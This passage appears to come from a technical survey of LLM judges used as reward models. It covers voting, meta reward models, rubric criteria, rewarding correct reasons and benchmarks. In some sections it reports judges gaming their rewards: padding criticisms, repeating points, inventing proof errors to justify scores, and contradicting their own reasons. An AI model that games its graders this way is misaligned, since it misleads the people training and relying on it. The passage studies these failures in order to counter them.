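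Voting reduces random errors but reinforces systematic ones, which helps to explain why it doesn't do more. Suppose the judge's errors are independent and a majority of five critiques decides. If each critique is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, because most of them miss the false claim about food, the majority is right 32% of the time.

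Voting helps only when the scores vary as well as the critiques. Liu and colleagues also tested CLoud, an older design in which the model writes a critique and a separate layer turns it into a score. Eight votes added only 0.3 points to its accuracy, because the scores hardly changed even when the critiques did.

The researchers expected varied principles to make voting more useful because they thought each set would cover a different point of view. Their results support this only slightly. With eight votes, the judge scored 0.7 points higher than with greedy decoding when it wrote principles, and 0.5 points higher when it didn't. Principles improved the verdicts with or without voting.

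They also present voting as an alternative to a larger judge. On RewardBench, 32 votes from the 27-billion-parameter judge scored 88.5, about the same as one critique from a 671-billion-parameter version (88.4). But the larger judge was trained on only 50,000 critiques, without reinforcement learning, so it might have scored higher with full training.

### Keeping only the best critiques

Some critiques are plainly worse than others, and a total counts them all equally. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta reward model, to decide which critiques should count. It reads the prompt, the responses, and one complete critique with its principles and scores, and it returns a number m. It learned from critiques labelled 1 if they gave the best response the top score and 0 if they didn't. With p = sigmoid(m) as the predicted probability of a right verdict, the cross-entropy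 loss is

loss = −log p if the verdict was right, and −log(1 − p) if it was wrong.

A prediction of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 if the verdict was right and 2.30 if it was wrong. Some of the training critiques came from DeepSeek-GRM itself, so that the training data would include the kinds of error the meta reward model had to detect.

At judging time, the builder samples k critiques, keeps those with the highest meta rewards (half of them by default), and adds up only their scores. Suppose the judge writes four critiques of the ibuprofen responses:

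| Critique | Score for A | Score for B | Meta reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 0.2 |
| Total of all four | 24 | 28 | |
| Total of 1 and 3 | 15 | 11 | |

Two critiques favor each response. B wins the full total by 28 to 24 because the fourth critique has a gap of six points and the others have gaps of two. A critique with extreme scores therefore has more influence on the total, whether or not it is a better critique. The meta reward model keeps only the first and third critiques, so A wins by 15 to 11.

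The paper gives a real example with two short programs that calculate a sequence of numbers. One is correct, and the other adds an extra term. The first critique reports a mistake in both programs and scores each 8. Its meta reward is −15.8, a probability of almost zero. The other two critiques score the correct program higher, by 9 to 5 and 10 to 7, and their meta rewards are 1.3 and 1.7, or probabilities of 0.79 and 0.84. The correct program wins by 27 to 20 with all three critiques and by 19 to 12 without the first, so the filter did not change the winner.

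The first critique's very low meta reward is weak evidence that the meta reward model can judge code. The labelling rule always counts a tie between the responses as wrong, so the model can learn to reject ties without checking any code. The critique with the highest meta reward also wrongly implies that the faulty program leaves out two terms.

With 32 critiques, the meta reward model raised the average score from 71.0 to 72.8. With 8 critiques the score was 72.0, so filtering a few critiques was better than counting many. The number kept made little difference to the average, as long as it was more than one, but it mattered a lot on particular benchmarks:

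| Critiques kept out of 32 | Average score | Questions with checkable answers | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.5 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| 8 | 72.7 | 64.7 | 69.1 |
| 16 | 72.8 | 63.2 | 70.3 |
| All 32 (no filter) | 71.0 | 60.4 | 69.7 |
| Scalar reward model instead of the judge | 68.6 | 66.7 | 57.9 |

On questions with checkable answers, using only the critique with the highest meta reward worked best. On helpfulness and harmlessness, this scored 4.5 points lower than not filtering. A builder should therefore choose how many critiques to keep by testing on prompts like those the policy will see.

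### What the filter learns

A high meta reward doesn't show that a critique is sound, because the labels record only whether the critique picked the right winner. If A is the right winner, a critique that prefers A on the grounds that ibuprofen is an antibiotic is still labelled 1. A careful critique that finds every fault is labelled 0 if it picks the wrong winner because it weighs the faults differently from the labellers.

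The meta reward model may not need the critique's reasoning. Since it reads the prompt and the responses, it could estimate which response is better and then check whether the critique's scores agree. It would then be an ordinary reward model that expresses its preference by selecting critiques. The last row of the table fits this explanation. The scalar model, which Liu and colleagues built from the same base, was strong on the benchmark of checkable answers and weak on the one for helpfulness and harmlessness. When the meta reward model had the most influence, choosing one critique out of 32, the results moved toward the scalar model's on both benchmarks. They also did so on a third benchmark, of ordinary human preferences, but not on RewardBench. This evidence is only suggestive, because the paper doesn't include the obvious control of selecting the critiques whose verdicts match the scalar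 model's.

The meta reward model and the judge also both start from Gemma-2-27B and learn from much of the same preference data. If the base model has learned the false claim that taking ibuprofen with food removes its risk, the judge may credit B for making that claim, and the meta reward model may give the critique a high score. Using a different base model for one of them would make shared errors less likely, though both would still learn from many of the same labels.

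One of the paper's failure cases shows how much depends on those labels. A user asked for cryptocurrency recommendations with live prices, then complained that the prices were wrong. One response admitted it had no access to live prices and explained how to find them. The other supplied new prices. The judge preferred the first by 7 to 5, and the researchers count this as an error because the label prefers the second. The judge seems to have been right, unless the second response really had live data. During training, the same label would have given the judge's critique a reward of −1 and trained the meta reward model to discard it.

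Liu and colleagues read ten wrong verdicts from each benchmark. The principles were usually sensible, and the errors more often arose because the judge couldn't apply them: the response was too complex, the task involved something like counting, or the judge lacked expert knowledge. Sometimes the weights it had chosen caused the error. Neither voting nor filtering can supply missing knowledge. On questions with checkable answers, the judge's accuracy was 59.8% on its own, 60.4% with 32 votes, 64.7% with the best filter in that comparison, and 91.6% when it could see a reference answer. Where reference answers are available, it makes sense to use them before adding votes.

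*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses human-written critiques to train a meta reward model, whose output influences how the judge is trained.

### Criteria written before the judge sees a response

DeepSeek-GRM applies one set of principles to all the responses in a request, but a judge that scores each response in a separate request may write different criteria each time. *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having the judge first write criteria from the prompt alone. The judge then scores each response separately on those criteria, from 0 to 10 in half points, and can adjust a score for something the criteria missed.

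They first tried this with an untrained model, Qwen3-Max, on three benchmarks with 2, 4 and 6 responses per prompt. Shared criteria raised accuracy by 0.3, 1.0 and 1.5 points, respectively, compared with writing new criteria for every response. The gain may grow with the number of responses, as the researchers argue, but the benchmarks also differ in other ways. The builder can also store and read shared criteria before any response exists, and the judge can't tailor them to a response it already likes.

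Splitting the work also lets the builder reward the criteria separately from the scoring. In training, the judge writes four sets of criteria per prompt and uses each set to score the preferred and the rejected response twice. Each of the preferred response's two scores is compared with each of the rejected response's, and the reward for the criteria is the share of these four comparisons in which the preferred response scores higher. Suppose the preferred response, A, gets 8 and 6.5 under one set of criteria, and the rejected response, B, gets 7 and 6. A scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the criteria earn 0.75. The evaluation that gave A an 8 earns 1 because 8 is higher than both of B's scores, and the one that gave A a 6.5 earns 0.5 because 6.5 is higher than only one of them.

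This is more precise than a single +1 or −1, but every reward still comes from the preference label. If people preferred the longer response, a criterion that favours length gets a high reward.

The resulting judge, CE-RM-4B, has only 4 billion parameters and was trained with reinforcement learning on about 5,700 preference pairs. It averaged 77.4% across five benchmarks with one run, 79.2% with two runs averaged and 80.2% with four. On RewardBench it scored 89.0 with one run, compared with 86.0 for DeepSeek-GRM, although CE-RM-4B started from a newer base model. Training the criteria mattered somewhat less than these totals suggest. When Hu and colleagues gave the finished judge criteria from a version saved before reinforcement learning, its accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 81.1% to 80.0%.

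Liu and colleagues had left the training of a policy to future work. Hu and colleagues did it, using GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter policy for 250 steps. They tested the result on Arena-Hard, in which a strong language model judges answers to difficult requests:

| Judge that supplied the reward | Responses per group | Arena-Hard, first version | Second version, hard prompts | Second version, creative writing |
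|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | – | 66.5 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| CompassJudger1-32B | 4 | 75.0 | 13.4 | 27.1 |
| Similar judge without shared criteria | 4 | 71.0 | 12.9 | 37.6 |
| CE-RM-4B | 4 | 75.7 | 16.3 | 42.9 |
| CE-RM-4B, average of four runs | 4 | 78.3 | 17.6 | 48.0 |
| CE-RM-4B | 8 | 77.6 | 18.2 | 49.1 |

Shared criteria clearly helped, and so did averaging over four runs, especially in creative writing. This is better evidence for voting than a benchmark of fixed responses, because it measures the effect on a policy. Doubling the group from four responses to eight worked about as well as averaging. It took 8 evaluations per prompt instead of 16, but the policy had to generate twice as many responses. When judging takes most of the computation, a larger group is probably the better choice. All these scores come from a language model, so they can't rule out that the policy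 learned what language models like.

### Later judges

Several later projects try to make self-written criteria more reliable. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) introduces Rubric-ARM, which trains one model to write rubrics and another to judge with them, updating them in turns to keep the training stable. The paper reports an average gain of 4.7%. *Rationale Matters* (2026) uses a second model to train judges of images and text, so that they learn to write rubrics that work for other models too. In one example, a judge trained without the second model wrote a repetitive rubric and picked the wrong winner, while a judge trained with a suitable second model wrote more specific criteria and chose correctly. The paper's judge scored 75.2% on a benchmark where the best earlier open model had scored 73.8%.

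The supply of labels limits all these methods. *ConsistRM* (2026) replaces labels with the judge's agreement with itself across several outputs, in effect using voting as a training signal. This saves labeling costs, but a judge that misses the same false claim every time still counts as perfectly consistent. *EnGRICH* (2026) instead draws reusable criteria from human-written critiques and applies them to preference data that has only verdicts.

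Much smaller judges have since outscored DeepSeek-GRM on some tests. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, CE-RM-4B scored 69.7 on questions with checkable answers, while DeepSeek-GRM, which has almost seven times as many parameters, scored 59.8. The scalar model that Liu and colleagues built from the same base as DeepSeek-GRM scored 66.7 on those questions, so writing critiques doesn't guarantee better verdicts than outputting a single score.

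### How AI companies use them

AI companies now use judges of this kind to train their own models. DeepSeek's report on its newest series, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes dropping scalar reward models for tasks that a program can't check. The company writes rubrics for these tasks, and the policy acts as the judge. Reinforcement learning improves its judging alongside its other abilities. According to the report, this gives very robust scores and needs few human labels, but the description of the method doesn't compare the policy with a separate judge. The obvious risk is that the policy will miss its own errors. If it has wrongly learned that food makes ibuprofen safe, it will make that claim in its response and then mark the response as accurate.

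*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a separate judge that compares each response with a fixed reference response. The judge reasons about the pair and outputs its confidence that the new response is better, which becomes a Bradley–Terry win rate and then the reward. Because every comparison uses the same reference, the number of judgments grows only in proportion to the number of responses. The judge lowers its confidence for excessive length, and responses with invented citations or overconfident claims get a reward of zero whatever their other merits. StepFun also uses a meta-judge, but to train the judge rather than filter its votes.

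Shopee, an online retailer, uses a simpler reward in *Each Prompt Matters* (2025). Its judge writes a rubric and an evaluation, then decides whether the response is better than, equal to or worse than a reference answer. The reward is 0 if the response is worse and 1 otherwise. The judge's decision is easy to read, but the policy learns nothing from a GRPO group in which every response beats the reference, because all the rewards are the same.

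The descriptions of the judges for DeepSeek-V4 and Step 3.5 Flash don't mention voting, and the computation it requires is a likely reason. StepFun's training on human preferences uses batches of 512 prompts with 8 responses each, or 4,096 responses to judge. With 32 votes per response, the judge would have to write 131,072 critiques before the policy's next round of updates. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* limited its judge to one critique for each order of the two responses to save computation.

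Repeated judging is more practical when building the judge's training data, because the data only has to be built once. For *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), the developers had a partly trained judge assess each example three times, then used known answers to select the good judgments. This is much like the rejection sampling in DeepSeek-GRM's first stage.

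## Training judges to give correct reasons as well as correct verdicts

DeepSeek-GRM and CE-RM-4B learned from preference labels, which record the winning response but not why it won. Suppose a judge trained this way finds sound reasons for 60% of pairs and guesses on the other 40%. Half of its guesses will be right, so its accuracy is 60% + 20% = 80%. A quarter of its correct verdicts are therefore lucky guesses, which training rewards as much as verdicts based on sound reasons.

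If a judge with accuracy a either knows which of two responses is better or guesses at random, the share of its correct verdicts that come from guessing is (1 − a)/a. That share is 43% at 70% accuracy and still 11% at 90%.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (January 2026) measured this share on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset in which people also wrote critiques of the responses. The critique was unsound in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a 7-billion-parameter judge's. Correct verdicts with unsound critiques were very rare on mathematics problems, where a wrong derivation rarely ends in the right number. The formula gives 22% for Gemini's 82% accuracy on HelpSteer3, so guessing could account for most of its correct verdicts with unsound critiques.

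In one example, two responses explained the causes of the French Revolution. The judge called both factually correct and preferred the first for its structure. The human critic also preferred the first, but because the second contained historical errors.

These percentages may be somewhat too high. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each critique with the human one and counted it as unsound if the two had too little in common, so a valid point that the human critic left out would count against the judge.

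Correct reasons matter when a judge is used as a reward, though they might not matter to a builder who only needs the winner. The judge will have to score responses unlike those it was trained on. For example, preferring the better-structured response no longer helps identify the better one once the policy structures everything well.

### Comparing critiques with human ones

Asking another model directly whether a critique is sound worked poorly. The researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand and tried several ways of predicting the labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time when it judged a critique directly, and 92% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique. The cheaper GPT-5-mini was right 49% and 86% of the time, respectively. The size of Gemini's improvement is uncertain because it amounts to only nine critiques, but all three models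 tested did much better with a human critique for comparison.

The comparison produces an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the judge's main points that match a human one, and recall is the share of the human points that the judge made. Suppose a human critic makes two points about the ibuprofen responses: B's claim about food is false, and A explains the risk correctly. A judge that makes both points and one other has a precision of 2/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.8. A judge that makes only the first point and adds two remarks about style has an F1 of 0.4.

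GPT-5-mini makes these comparisons during training, and each critique earns

- −1 if its format is invalid;
- 0 if its verdict is wrong;
- 1 if its verdict is right but its F1 is 0.5 or less;
- 1 + λ if its verdict is right and its F1 is above 0.5, where λ is a number between 0 and 1.

With the bonus, the judge can learn from a GRPO group in which every critique picks the right winner. If two of four such critiques also match the human critique, those two get an advantage of +1 and the other two get −1, regardless of λ.

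The judge learned to exploit the comparison. When the researchers used recall instead of F1, the judge listed as many criticisms as it could. With F1, it began repeating the same criticism late in a long training run, so the researchers had to instruct the comparing model to check for repeats.

### Predicting what a human critic would say

Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs came with human critiques. For the rest, the researchers trained a meta-judge, the MetaRM, to predict the reward that comparing the judge's critique with a human one would give. The MetaRM takes the prompt, both responses and the judge's critique, and outputs one number. Training minimises the squared difference between this number and the reward calculated from the human critique. The MetaRM has much better information about reasons than DeepSeek-GRM's meta reward model, which filters votes and was trained only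 on whether verdicts were right or wrong.

The judge's critiques change as it trains, so the MetaRM has to change too. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The judge writes eight critiques for each pair in the batch.
2. For pairs with a human critique, GPT-5-mini compares the critiques and the program calculates the rewards.
3. The MetaRM trains on these new rewards.
4. The updated MetaRM predicts the bonus for the other pairs. As before, wrong verdicts earn 0.
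5. GRPO updates the judge on all the pairs.

A MetaRM that stayed frozen after its initial training started out about as accurate as one that kept being updated, then got steadily worse. In a smaller experiment, half of the pairs had human critiques. The 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 53.5% across seven benchmarks when only that half could earn the bonus, 54.9% with a frozen MetaRM for the other half, and 55.5% with an updated one. Updating the MetaRM too fast lowered the average to 54.1%, which was worse than freezing it. Giving the bonus to only half of the pairs was worse than giving it to none, which the researchers attribute to conflicting rewards.

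With the full dataset, the judge averaged 63.4%, compared with 61.6% for the same judge trained on verdicts alone. The paper gives 64.8% for the first figure, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%. When the researchers used each judge to train a policy, the new judge's policy won 52% of comparisons and the other won 39%, averaged over four language models that evaluated the responses. The margin ranged from 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro as the evaluator to less than 6 with two of the others. The new judge's policy also wrote shorter responses, so length doesn't explain its lead. The method made each step of judge training 26% slower for the 7-billion-parameter judge and 17% slower for a 32-billion-parameter one.

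*EnGRICH*, which proposes a rival method, later tested this one on two other base models, using 60,000 training pairs, and reported weaker results. The method scored 0.3 points higher than training on verdicts alone with one model and 0.2 points lower with the other. The general idea of rewarding reasons has more support than this particular method.

### Counting the reasons

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared critiques in finer detail, reason by reason. GPT-5 divided each human critique into separate reasons, such as "Response A omits the product name", and dropped general remarks. The judge lists its own reasons, and another model pairs them with the human ones. Each reason can belong to only one pair, so a single broad complaint can't match several specific ones. The judge's rationale consistency is the share of human reasons that are matched,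 averaged over all examples.

In one example, a user asked for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. People gave four reasons for their verdict, including that one response left out the game's name and broke the limit. OpenAI's o3 picked the same winner and gave three of the four reasons. The smaller o3-mini also picked that winner but gave none of these reasons. It praised the emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length.

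Across 19 models, the highest consistency was only about 0.4, and o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's despite similar accuracy. Some of the shortfall probably comes from the measure, since two careful people wouldn't list exactly the same reasons either. Wang and colleagues call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". That term usually refers to a model that behaves well in training to protect other goals, and these experiments give no evidence of such an intention.

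For training, they multiply a verdict reward of 1 or 0 by the average precision of the reasons:

average precision = (1/H) Σ (matches among the first k reasons)/k,

where H is the number of human reasons and the sum covers each position k at which the judge's reason has a match. With three human reasons, a judge whose first and third reasons match gets (1/1 + 2/3)/3 = 0.56. If its third and fourth match instead, it gets (1/3 + 2/4)/3 = 0.28, so it pays to put the most important reasons first. A right verdict with no matching reason earns nothing. The formula never penalizes extra reasons at the end of the list, which is the weakness that the other judge exploited under recall, so a builder should limit the length of the list.

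They trained two versions of the same judge, one on verdicts alone and one on the combined reward. Both earned nearly the same reward for their verdicts throughout training, but their reasons diverged:

| Judge | Consistency, general prompts | Consistency, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Trained on verdicts alone | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 0.37 | 0.25 |

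Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse than before training. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, while under the combined reward it fell below 0.1%. On the creative writing examples, which came from a different domain and a different group of annotators, the combined reward mostly prevented a decline and added little improvement.

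The judges' verdicts also became more accurate. Averaged over two difficult benchmarks, accuracy rose from 76.8% to 82.9% for a 14-billion-parameter judge and from 80.3% to 84.6% for a 30-billion-parameter judge. A policy trained with the larger judge scored 69.1 on creative writing, compared with 62.0 for one trained with the verdict-only judge. On other difficult prompts it led by only 2 points, which is within the margin of error. Rewarding reasons alone was not enough, because the judge then began giving verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

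### Checklists learned from human critiques

The MetaRM turns everything it has learned about a critique into one number, so the judge never learns which point it missed. *EnGRICH* keeps the points separate. Its meta-judge has two parts. One reads the prompt and both responses and writes a checklist of points that a good critique should cover. The other marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. With m, u and e as the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points,

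critique score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A critique that covers two of four points, omits one and gets one wrong scores 4/7, or 0.57. A critique that covers two and omits the other two scores 4/6, or 0.67. The judge's reward is 1 plus a multiple of this score if its verdict is right, and 0 if its verdict is wrong.

The checklist writer first learns from 12,000 human critiques. The other 48,000 pairs have only preference labels. On those pairs, it receives a reward when its checklist scores critiques with correct verdicts higher than critiques with incorrect ones. This lets it keep learning on new kinds of prompts, though the labels are again its only training signal on those pairs.

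The checklists also help when every critique in a group picks the wrong winner, which would normally teach the judge nothing. The judge is given one of its failed critiques with the checklist and the marks, but not the right verdict, and writes a new one. If the new critique picks the right winner, it replaces the failed one.

Removing parts of the method from a 12-billion-parameter judge gave these results, with accuracy averaged over seven benchmarks:

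| Version | Accuracy | Right verdicts with unsound critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.3% | 17.1% |
| No second attempts | 69.3% | 19.9% |
| No critique score in the reward | 68.2% | 25.8% |
| Checklists only where human critiques exist | 67.4% | 22.1% |
| Checklist writer frozen after its initial training | 66.7% | 23.0% |

Ordinary GRPO on verdicts scored 67.4%, so the method lost its entire accuracy advantage when the checklist writer was frozen. This is consistent with the decay of the frozen MetaRM, and suggests that a meta-judge may add little accuracy unless the builder keeps updating it.

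The judge trained on verdicts alone slightly lowered a policy's score for following precise instructions, from 84.8 to 83.7, while the *EnGRICH* judge raised it to 87.1. The policy's creative writing score rose from 15.2 to 19.2 with the verdict-only judge and to 21.4 with the *EnGRICH* judge.

### Catching invented errors

Human critiques of chat responses help a judge find the faults that matter. With mathematical proofs, a judge can also report faults that don't exist. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a judge to read a proof, list its errors and score it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. At first the reward was

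R_score = 1 − |judge's score − expert's score|,

as long as the format was valid. For a flawed proof, the judge could earn the full reward by giving the right score and making up an error to justify it.

Mathematicians therefore rated the judge's analyses, also as 0, 0.5 or 1, on whether the reported errors existed and justified the score. Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier on these ratings, then continued training the judge with the reward

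R = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating. A judge that gives a flawed proof the right score but invents the error now gets 1 × 1 × 0 = 0.

The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. But the quality ratings came from the meta-verifier that had supplied the training reward, so we would expect some rise even if the judge had only learned what the meta-verifier rates highly. Ratings from mathematicians would be much better evidence.

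The meta-verifier also made it possible to label new proofs without experts. Checking whether a reported error is real is easier than finding it, so Shao and colleagues divided the work:

1. The judge analyses a proof n times.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports an error m times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score.
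4. If no analysis contains a valid error, the proof gets a 1.
5. In any other case, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

This works better than a majority vote for subtle errors. If each analysis has a 20% chance of finding an error, a majority vote of 16 analyses will almost certainly miss it, but at least two will find it 86% of the time. In the last two rounds of training, the procedure replaced expert labels entirely, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks.

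The finished judge provided the reward for training a model to write proofs. That model also had to assess its own proof, and its reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for the assessment. A wrong proof earned 0.24 if the model described its errors accurately and 0 if the model presented it as correct. Expert graders found that the model, using a great deal of computation, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This shows that the whole system works, but not how much the meta-verifier contributed.

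*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge et al., 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that largely follows this design. The team dropped the reward for self-assessment, and the system still reached the gold-medal threshold at the 2026 Olympiad. It accepted a proof only if the proof received full marks in all 16 judgments. On a test set weighted toward difficult proofs, this rule accepted only 1% of the incorrect proofs but rejected 81% of the correct ones. The high rejection rate for correct proofs is a reason to check objections before acting on them.

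Judges can agree and still be wrong. One accepted proof relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a third version of the model judged it eight more times and gave it full marks each time. A jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave it 0. But at the Olympiad itself, that jury and the system's own judges both overrated two proofs that the official graders gave one point out of seven. Under the labelling procedure in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, if every analysis misses a proof's error, the proof gets a 1, and the next version of the judge learns to accept that error.

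### Who checks the meta-judge?

If a judge needs a meta-judge because it makes mistakes, the meta-judge presumably needs checking too. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DUAL RM*, call this the "Matryoshka Doll Problem" and propose assessing a critique by its effects. Their judge writes several critiques of the same pair of responses, each based on a different criterion. A language model revises both responses following each critique, and an ordinary scalar reward model scores them before and after revision.

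Under the rule that worked best, if the response the judge preferred still scores higher after the revisions, the critique's meta-reward is the improvement in the other response. If the preferred response now scores lower, the meta-reward is negative and equal in size to the gap.

Suppose the judge prefers A in the ibuprofen example, and the scalar model gives A 4 and B 2. A critique that points out the false claim about food leads to revised scores of 5 for A and 4.5 for B, so it earns 2.5. A critique that only mentions B's style raises B to 2.3 and earns 0.3. But if the first critique had raised B to 5.1, it would have earned −0.1. The rule can therefore give a critique a negative reward for improving the weaker response too much.

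On RewardBench, the trained judge's accuracy was 88.4% with one criterion and 91.1% when the meta-reward chose the best of ten. The scalar model that supplied the scores was 96.4% accurate, so a builder who needs only the verdict would do better to use it directly. Scores from a weak scalar model, with an accuracy of 74.5%, still raised the judge's accuracy to 89.5%. The way a critique changes a response therefore seems to provide some information beyond the scalar model's own preference.

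This doesn't end the regress, though, because the scalar model learned from preference data and makes its own mistakes. Liang and colleagues warn that it can be unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of response. Their GRPO reward still uses preference labels, too. It rescales the meta-rewards in each group to between 0 and 1 and adds 1 if the verdict is right, so a wrong verdict with the group's best meta-reward gets the same reward as a right verdict with the group's worst.

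A revision may also improve on the original answer with little help from the critique. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter model revised its answers to writing tasks with different kinds of feedback. Its average score, initially 72.3, rose by 0.97 points with no critique, by 0.55 with a critique of some other response, and by 2.78 with a critique of the response it was revising. About a third of the 2.78-point gain therefore came from having a second try.

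TAIScore, their reward for training critics, is meant to separate the two. A large model reads the response, critique and revision, then rates from 1 to 10 whether the critique found a real weakness, whether the reviser followed it, and whether that aspect of the response improved. The 2.78-point gain came from a critic trained on this reward. A critic rewarded only for better revisions produced a gain of 2.11 points, and one rewarded only for how good its critiques looked produced a gain of 1.90. In a separate test, larger critics wrote critiques that looked better but hardly improved the revisions.

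Rewarding a critic for successful revisions is more suitable for training a critic that advises a writer than for training a judge that supplies rewards. If the policy can't correct a serious error, the critic has an incentive to mention an error that is easier to fix, whereas a judge should report the serious error either way.

TAIScore also uses a model as the meta-judge again. To check its ratings, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rate the critiques for 200 prompts, and it chose the same best critique 89.5% of the time. The ratings are therefore not peculiar to one model, but only people or a reliable reference answer can expose an error that both models make. Experts who have time to check only a few critiques should include some that every model approved, because disagreement between models already draws attention to the others.

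## Testing a judge before it is used as a reward

A builder can test most parts of a judge before training: which responses it prefers, its scores on single criteria, the reasons in its critiques, and the weights that combine those scores into a reward. These tests all use existing responses, so good results are a reason to start training but don't guarantee its outcome.

### Preference benchmarks

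A preference benchmark is a set of prompts for which the better response is known. In the simplest kind, a judge's accuracy is the share of response pairs in which it scores the better response higher, and guessing gives 50%. RewardBench sorts its pairs into ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Its successor, RewardBench 2, covers varied preferences, and JudgeBench uses difficult pairs. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *RubricEval* that these benchmarks check only the overall choice.

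Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, found that a judge can do worse on such a benchmark and still train a better policy. They had a model write a checklist for each of 130,000 user instructions. A 72-billion-parameter judge then scored two responses to each instruction from 0 to 100 on every item, and the researchers averaged 25 scores per item. If a program could check an item, such as whether a keyword appeared, they averaged its result with the judge's score. They treated the response with the higher weighted total as the better one.

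They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on the resulting pairs with DPO, a method that learns directly from labelled pairs and needs no reward model while the policy trains. They also trained policies on labels from two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and from the same judge without a checklist:

| Source of the labels | RewardBench | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
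| None (untrained policy) | – | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 93.7 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 88.2 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | – | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Judge with a checklist | 80.2 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The RewardBench column gives the judge's mean accuracy across the harder chat, safety and reasoning categories. The other columns give the policy's scores. FollowBench and InFoBench test the policy on detailed instructions, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval test it on general requests.

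Only the checklist labels improved the policy on all four tests. But Skywork's policy did better on both tests of general requests, so the checklist judge was better mainly for teaching a policy to follow detailed instructions. The checklist judge's RewardBench score may also be too low, because the model that wrote the checklists first saw sample responses of varying quality for training but not for RewardBench. Training with checklists written without samples produced a weaker policy, which scored 72.8 on FollowBench.

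One reason for the mismatch is that accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gap between two scores. Asked for a sentence containing "dense", a model wrote two good ones. Skywork scored them 33.1 and 8.0, while the checklist judge scored them 97.3 and 96.6. A policy trained on Skywork's scores would learn a strong preference between two equally good answers. The judge without a checklist failed to separate a good answer from a bad one, giving 100 to both a correct Spanish translation and a garbled mixture of languages. The checklist judge scored these 95.2 and 0.

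Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and concluded that accuracy on fixed responses only roughly predicts the outcome of training. In one study, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it started, and judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In another, a far more accurate checker of mathematical answers added only 0.8 points to the policy's score.

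A benchmark is therefore most useful for ruling a judge out, and its category scores are more informative than the average. The checklist judge was only 71.4% accurate on safety pairs, and Viswanathan and colleagues warn that their method is not a substitute for safety training.

### Agreement on single criteria

A judge that marks criteria separately needs a test that checks each mark. Xie and colleagues, who compared written verdicts, log-odds and probes in small judges, built one called PointRubric. It has 1,042 prompts with six criteria each. Two are mandatory and count three times as much as the other four, which concern quality. Of the four responses to each prompt, one was written to meet every criterion, one to fail, and one to comply partly, while the fourth came from a model that had not seen the rubric. GPT-4o supplied the 25,008 reference marks. A person re-marked 600 of them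 and agreed with GPT-4o on 90.9%, after weighting. The disagreements were mostly about matters such as completeness and clarity.

On PointRubric, a 1.7-billion-parameter judge agreed with the reference marks 51.8% of the time with written verdicts, 76.6% with log-odds and 87.5% with a probe. An 8-billion-parameter judge agreed 88.8%, 90.7% and 91.4% of the time, respectively. The larger judge's written verdicts were therefore slightly better than the smaller judge's probe, whereas they were much worse on the science questions described earlier. PointRubric may be easier because some of its responses are good or bad by design, while a policy's responses are mostly somewhere in between.

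Agreement also depends on which model wrote the responses. When Xie and colleagues added answers from two other models to the science test, the small probe's score fell from 0.84 to 0.74. A builder should therefore test the judge on the policy's own responses.

Pan and colleagues built a much harder test from criteria that judges disagree about. Four models marked responses against checklists that people had written or checked. The researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed, then had the models mark the rest again, one at a time and with reasons. The 2,034 criteria on which the models now agreed became the easy set. For the others, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four models' reasons and gave their own verdicts. The 1,452 criteria on which these two agreed became the hard set.

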